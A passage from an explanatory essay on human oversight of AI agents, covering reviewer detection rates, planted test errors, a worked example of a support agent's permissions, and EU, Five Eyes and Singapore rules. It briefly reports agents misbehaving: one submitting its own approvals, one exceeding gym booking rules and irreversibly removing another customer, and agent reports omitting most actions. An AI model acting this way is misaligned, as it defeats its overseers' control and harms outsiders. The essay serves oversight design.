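The batch needs to include the log or the changes themselves, because an agent's own report leaves out most of what it did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that reports referred to only about one action in eleven. A language model that read only the report could reconstruct about a fifth of the log. Leaving out actions isn't necessarily a fault, since readers rarely need a list of every file the agent opened. But the reports were no more or less complete in sessions that later needed correction, so readers can't use a report's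 level of detail to tell which sessions have problems.

A full log has the opposite problem of being tedious to read. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments on this, each with 12 people working with Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent. In the first, participants and the agent had to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts were wrong. One participant ordering a pizza with two side dishes believed an incorrect log entry showing three items in the basket, when there were only two.

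The researchers then built a display that set out the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. The experiment had only 12 participants, so it may not have been large enough to detect a modest gain in accuracy. Still, if a firm adopts a better display, faster reviews and more confident reviewers would not show that the reviewers catch more errors.

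Reviewers would probably catch more errors by checking the result against what they asked for than by judging whether the agent's steps look sensible. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. In an earlier comparison of three designs, people detected the fewest errors when they saw a flowchart of the agent's process and the most when they saw a list of the task's requirements.

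### Testing the reviewers

Firms rarely know their reviewers' detection rate, because they don't know how many of the approved actions were harmful. They can estimate it by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. Mitchell and colleagues call these errors canaries and suggest that a reviewer who misses one could get a break, a different task or more training.

Anthropic's experiment with paid testers shows that planting errors safely is practical, but not whether regular tests make reviewers more careful.

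The planted errors have to resemble real ones. People often missed silent defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, so a firm that plants only obvious mistakes will overestimate how well its reviewers catch real errors. Reviewers will also be more alert than in normal work if every fifth item contains a planted error, since real errors may be much rarer.

Review times and rejection rates are easier to collect. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviewers who approve just as much in less time, spend no longer on complicated work, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. But these signs are as ambiguous as the approval and comment rates discussed earlier, and a quick approval may come from an expert who knew where to look. A long exchange with an agent isn't proof of attention either. One person told Dissanayake and colleagues that such an exchange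 could be mindless if it consisted mostly of replies such as "this did not work, fix this".

Mitchell and colleagues concede that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to judge employees' performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. A reviewer who knows that her manager tracks review times and rejection rates can leave each item open for a minute before approving it and refuse a few harmless actions. Planted errors are harder to game, although reviewers may learn to recognise them. Reporting results only for a whole team would protect individuals and provide more data, but managers wouldn't know who needed help.

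### Breaks, practice and independent reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues also propose enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts that divide long or high-stakes work among several people. These measures have the advantage of not relying on people to notice when they are tired.

In Anthropic's experiment, testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands fell from about 17% to about 5% during a session. The experiment didn't test breaks, so it is unclear whether rest would restore attention. If breaks kept reviewers at their early rate all day, they would catch more than three times as many dangerous commands as at the later rate, but would still miss about 83%. Breaks look more worthwhile alongside fewer and clearer prompts than as a remedy for bad ones.

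Mitchell and colleagues want people to do the work regularly without AI to preserve their skill. They also suggest having reviewers record their own answer before they see the agent's, so that the agent's answer doesn't influence them. Both practices take time. A reviewer who works out every answer herself saves almost no time by using an agent, so answering first is practical only for a sample of the agent's work. Research on older forms of automation makes the loss of skill plausible, but nobody seems to have tested how much practice an agent's overseer needs.

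Reviewers also need a reason to reject an agent's output. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person overseeing the agent not benefit from approving its output, and that firms drop targets that reward volume. The software company described earlier did the opposite when it asked engineers to double their merged pull requests, since every rejection made that goal harder to reach. An independent reviewer requires extra staff time and may know less about the task, and a three-person company may have nobody suitable.

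Managers also have to decide how many agents to assign to each person. Tomašev and colleagues compare this to the number of employees one manager can supervise, which varies with the type of work, but give no figure for agents. Firms will probably have to find their own limit by measuring what share of errors people catch as they supervise more agents.

### Applying the measures to a nightly job

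Dana could combine several of these measures. Suppose her agent now also drafts replies to customers. It takes 60 actions a night, using 40 to label requests, four to draft replies and 16 for other work, such as fetching new requests.

Dana gives the agent its own account in the support system and removes every connector it doesn't need. The account can read requests, change labels and save drafts, but it can't send messages, delete anything or export customer data. Each night's credential lasts an hour, and the permission behind it expires after 90 days. The agent changes labels without asking because Dana can change them back, but it saves its replies as drafts for her to review in the morning.

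She also uses a simple version of Shajari's idea. She has tested the agent only on English requests from the current web form. If the form changes or requests arrive in another language, the agent can only suggest labels until she has checked a new sample.

Her weekly workload might look like this, assuming that the agent runs every night:

| Task | Amount | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Read every draft before sending it | 28 drafts, 2 minutes each | 56 minutes |
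| Read one randomly chosen night's full log | 60 actions, 20 seconds each | 20 minutes |
| Label random requests from the other nights before seeing the agent's labels | 40 requests, 30 seconds each | 20 minutes |
| Compare each night's summary with the totals in the log | 7 nights, 2 minutes each | 14 minutes |
| Total | | 110 minutes |

Dana would review 124 of the week's 420 actions individually: all 28 drafts, 80 of the 280 labels and 16 of the 112 other actions. That is 30%, compared with 17% when she read five transcripts a month. Answering a 20-second prompt for every action would take 140 minutes. She would spend about half her review time on the drafts, which make up only 7% of the actions, because she can't take back a sent reply. Labelling requests herself would also keep her in practice.

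To estimate how well Dana reviews drafts, a colleague plants a faulty one each week. It might read well but give a 60-day refund period when the firm allows 30. The support system won't send the planted draft even if Dana approves it.

After four weeks, Dana has caught three of the four planted errors, or 75%. She can conclude very little from that, because the 95% confidence interval, a range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 30% to 95%. After 20 weeks, she has caught 14 of 20, or 70%, with an interval from 48% to 85%. Catching 70 of 100 would narrow the interval to between 60% and 78%, but at one planted error a week, that would take almost two years. Five people doing similar reviews could collect 100 results in 20 weeks, but the estimate would then be for the group rather than for Dana.

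Small samples also make a gradual decline hard to detect. If Dana catches only 10 of the next 20 errors, her rate will have fallen from 70% to 50%, but a drop that size could easily be due to chance. With a single reviewer, planting one error a week can show that she has almost stopped reading, but not that she has become slightly less careful.

By the three-factor measure, Dana prevents about 70% of the harm from bad replies (1.0 × 0.7 × 1.0), because she reviews every draft, catches about 70% of the faulty ones and can stop all of those. After 20 weeks, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%, and it applies only to errors like the planted ones. For labels, her coverage is 29%. If she recognises 80% of the wrong labels she reviews and can still correct them all, she catches about 23% of all wrong labels. She might accept that for routine requests but not for urgent ones,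 so she could have the agent list every request it marks as spam and check the list herself each morning.

When the agent's permission expires after 90 days, Dana will have results from about 13 planted errors and roughly 500 requests that she labelled herself. She can use them to decide whether to renew the agent's access and whether it still needs her approval for every reply.

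## Whether rules should require a person to approve agent actions

Dana chose which of her agent's actions should wait for her approval. A law could make that choice for her, but hardly any government body proposes requiring a person to approve everything an agent does. Most official texts require or recommend approval only for serious actions, or require that a person be able to step in. People disagree about whether such requirements do any good.

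### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is probably the best-known binding rule on human oversight of AI. It covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that they "can be effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves oddly, reverse its output, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. Oversight must also match the system's risks and level of autonomy. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign this work to people with suitable competence, training and authority.

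Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to approve each action. It requires people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it in only one case, remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in camera footage. At least two competent people must separately verify the match. EU or national law can waive the second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could do great harm.

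Suppose a firm's agent screens job applications over a weekend and sends 300 rejections. Article 14 doesn't require the recruiter to approve each one. She must be able to stop the agent and reverse its decisions, but by Monday morning it is too late to stop the rejections. If she notices a mistake, she can still write to the applicants again. The text leaves unclear whether a system is "effectively overseen" when it runs with nobody present.

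Article 14 also doesn't apply yet. High-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III originally had to comply from 2 August 2026. These include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. In July, lawmakers postponed the date to 2 December 2027 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly because the technical standards were late. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both dates.

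A system already on the market by then comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Companies that sell agents often replace the underlying model, so how many existing agents the rules cover will depend largely on whether a new model counts as a significant change.

### Whether office and coding agents fall under it

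An agent that fixes code or sorts support requests is probably outside Article 14, because high-risk status depends on what a system is for, and neither job is normally on the list of high-risk uses. Article 14 would cover an agent intended to rank job applicants.

General-purpose agents are harder to classify because their makers advertise them for almost anything. In May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines on classification. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads them as presuming that a broadly marketed system has high-risk purposes unless its provider clearly and consistently excludes them. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service may not be enough if the sales material mentions it. Another law firm, Arthur Cox, says that human involvement doesn't affect a system's classification. Enzai, a company that sells AI governance software, interprets the rules to mean that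 a firm can't avoid high-risk classification by dividing a hiring decision among several agents.

The guidelines won't settle the matter, because they won't be binding even in final form. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*. The July amendment includes "Agentic AI" in a list of codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems, but this doesn't make agents high-risk.

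### What governments advise

Guidance written specifically for agents goes further than Article 14 on approval, though it is voluntary. In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to prevent them from taking high-impact actions without prior human approval. They say designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions are high-impact. For example, if an agent asks to delete logs, the request should wait until a person has reviewed it, which also protects any later investigation.

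Taken literally, some of this advice would bring back the stream of approval prompts. The agencies give "network egress", meaning traffic that leaves the organisation's network, as one example of an action that needs a checkpoint. An agent that browses the web sends such traffic every time it opens a page, so a firm would have to narrow the rule, for instance to uploads or unfamiliar destinations.

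Scheduled Codex runs are unattended and normally take actions without human approval, so a firm that followed the agencies' advice could use them only if the sandbox made high-impact actions impossible.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, guidance for organisations from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends that a person approve high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and anything the user has reserved for their own approval. Including unusual behaviour helps with dangers that nobody listed in advance, such as an agent opening a database unrelated to its work. IMDA also suggests asking reviewers for a written reason before they approve or reject a high-risk action. When nobody is available to decide, it suggests refusing the action by default, which is most important for agents that run at night.

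In one of IMDA's case studies, Dayos, a Singapore software company, decided how much human review its internal IT requests needed by scoring how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, an engineer must approve the agent's fix. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

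The group of actions that don't involve an engineer includes requests for access, which Dayos treats as fully reversible. The company can withdraw access, but an employee who has already read a salary file will still know what was in it. The person who confirms the agent's proposal is also the one who asked for access, so they are unlikely to object.

### Autonomy that an agent has to earn

Principle 10 of the Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, July 2026) calls for human decisions at set points instead of approval of every action. It also proposes that developers use data on an agent's performance to decide when to relax approval requirements, instead of fixing the level of autonomy in advance. The contributors include academics, government officials, and staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, companies that all have a commercial interest in agents.

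This is sensible for common, minor mistakes, which soon show up in a record, but it works badly for rare, serious ones. If reviewers check *n* actions and find none harmful, the true rate of harmful actions could still be as high as about 3/*n*, the usual 95% upper limit. To show that fewer than one action in 10,000 is harmful, they would have to check about 30,000 actions and find none harmful. Dana reviews 124 a week, so she would need more than four and a half years, and the developer would almost certainly have replaced the model by then.

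The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful action they see. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. Careless reviewers would let an agent earn autonomy faster because they would report fewer problems. A rule based on earned autonomy therefore needs a separate test of the reviewers.

### The argument against mandated approval

Anthropic argued in its February study of agent autonomy that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. It wants policymakers to ask whether people can effectively monitor an agent and intervene. The company has an interest in this position, since mandatory approval would make its agents slower to use.

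The argument against requiring approval is still a good one. Reviewers catch few dangerous commands when approving actions, at least with ordinary prompts, so even if a law required approval for every action, they might still catch very few. The law would also use up time that reviewers could spend reading finished work. And it would mandate one way of supervising agents while developers change their products every few months.

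Almost any product could meet Anthropic's alternative standard, because a stop button and a log nominally put somebody in a position to intervene. If applied strictly, however, the standard would be demanding for unattended runs, including those on Anthropic's own cloud. Nobody can intervene in a scheduled task at 2 a.m. without knowing that something is wrong, so a firm would need alerts that reach a person, or a delay before the agent's actions take effect.

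Anthropic's objection also applies only to requiring approval for *every* action, which none of the guidance for organisations above recommends. A rule that a person must approve the deletion of a live database would produce few prompts, so it would cause little of the friction or fatigue that Anthropic describes.

### Green's argument about government algorithms

Doubts about required human oversight are older than today's agents. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies on governments' use of algorithms, for example to inform decisions about individuals. Some policies restricted fully automated decisions, while others required that officials be free to overrule the algorithm or that their involvement be meaningful.

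Green argues that these policies depend on abilities people mostly lack. Officials often rely too heavily on an algorithm's advice, and when they overrule it, they frequently make the decision worse. The policies can also do harm, because a promise of human oversight makes a flawed system look acceptable. An agency can then buy a system it should have rejected and blame the official at the end of the process when something goes wrong.

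If Green is right, then even before agents, people in many offices were approving machine recommendations they were unable to judge. A fall in the number of approvals would therefore exaggerate how much real checking has disappeared.

His evidence only partly applies to agents. An official reviewing a prediction that someone will commit a crime may have no way to tell at the time whether it is right. A person reviewing an agent's command often has an easier question to answer, such as whether the command deletes the customer table. Better approval prompts also help people catch more unsafe requests, so the weakness of human review comes at least partly from what reviewers are shown.

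Green and Anthropic are both skeptical of rules that require human approval, but they draw nearly opposite conclusions. Anthropic would let agents act while people monitor them. Before a government agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to show that using one is appropriate and that evidence supports the proposed oversight, and then to submit its case to public review. Under his approach, the agency may have to do without a system that nobody can oversee effectively.

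### The case for requiring a decision on grave actions

Even a poor reviewer can be worth having when the possible loss is large and there are few actions to approve. At Anthropic's average rate, Dana's agent would take about 170 irreversible actions a year, and reviewing each for two minutes would take her just under six hours. Suppose one of those actions would cost her firm $200,000. If she caught dangerous commands only as often as Anthropic's testers, who refused 13.6% of them, her reviews would still save the firm about $27,000 on average. Reviewing all 21,600 of the agent's actions at the same pace would take 720 hours and give no further protection against that loss.

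This argument is weaker when an automated check is also in place, but it may still hold when the possible loss is large. In Anthropic's experiment, people caught only six of the 1,053 dangerous commands that auto mode had missed. At that rate, if the possible loss is $200,000, Dana's six hours would save about $1,100 on average beyond what the check saves. That might be worth her time, but reviewing wouldn't be worth it for a possible loss of $2,000.

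Requiring a person to approve an agent's actions is also meant to make somebody answerable for them. The cybersecurity agencies want organisations to clearly assign responsibility for an agent's errors. An owner who gave an agent a vague instruction can say that she never asked for the result, unless she approved that specific action.

In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded to a news report about an AI assistant that had reserved gym classes further ahead than the booking rules allowed. The assistant had also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The agency recommended that a person review, approve and monitor what agents do, particularly where other users may be involved.

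An approval prompt would have made the gym member decide whether to remove someone else from the list and take responsibility for the decision. But the member wanted the class and so had a reason to approve. Agents' owners are already slow to notice harm to outsiders, and requiring their approval does little to protect those outsiders when the owners gain from the action. The gym's own software should have blocked the change.

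Green's point about blame also applies to a reviewer who has four seconds to approve a command she can't read. She may be blamed for a failure she had no real chance of preventing. A firm can avoid this by naming an owner who approves the agent's limits and is accountable for what it does within them. For a nightly job, this is more realistic than finding someone to approve each step.

Accountability alone therefore doesn't show that a person must approve particular actions. Defenders of an approval rule also need to claim that some decisions call for a person's judgement of the individual case. Someone might believe, for example, that no family should lose its housing benefit until a person has considered its circumstances. Evidence that an automated check makes fewer errors wouldn't refute this belief, because it is a moral view about how institutions should treat people. But the view requires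 the person to actually consider the case, and clicking "approve" doesn't show that they did.

### What a regulator could check

A logged click is easy to inspect, and every firm can produce one, but it shows only that somebody's account approved an action. In Manji's team, an agent had submitted some of the approvals, and a regulator who counted clicks would still have found a perfect record.

Article 14 is meant to require more than a person clicking "approve", but much of what it requires is hard to inspect. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) draws from the article a set of abilities that include interpreting outputs correctly and staying aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. A provider can prove that its manual warns about automation bias, but it can't tell from a log whether a tired reviewer still had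 the warning in mind.

IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond, and using data analysis to find reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's. The first two measures are as ambiguous as the similar ones that Mitchell and colleagues propose. Looking for unusual reviewers could backfire in a team where nearly everyone approves without reading, because it would flag the few who do read.

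A regulator could instead check each part of oversight directly:

- **Coverage.** The regulator draws a random sample from the full log of an agent's actions and asks who examined each one, and when. The log has to be one that the agent can't edit, which the cybersecurity agencies also recommend.
- **Detection.** The regulator, or an auditor it trusts, plants errors and counts how many the reviewers catch. A firm that chose its own test errors would be tempted to choose easy ones.
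- **Stopping and undoing.** The regulator asks the firm to halt an agent and restore a deleted record, preferably at an hour when the agent normally runs alone.

These checks take more work than counting clicks, and a small firm would need to plant errors for years to measure its detection rate precisely. Regulators could combine results from many firms that use the same agent, or limit the tests to high-impact actions. They would also have to set a minimum detection rate, with little evidence to base it on. Requiring firms to measure and report the rate would be a reasonable start. A firm that found its reviewers caught only one in seven dangerous actions would then have to improve the prompts, restrict the agent's access or explain why it had done neither.

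The word "effectively" in Article 14 seems to allow an EU regulator to ask for such figures. Whether any regulator does will probably depend on the delayed technical standards, which could define effective oversight by what reviewers catch or require only a stop button and instructions in the manual.
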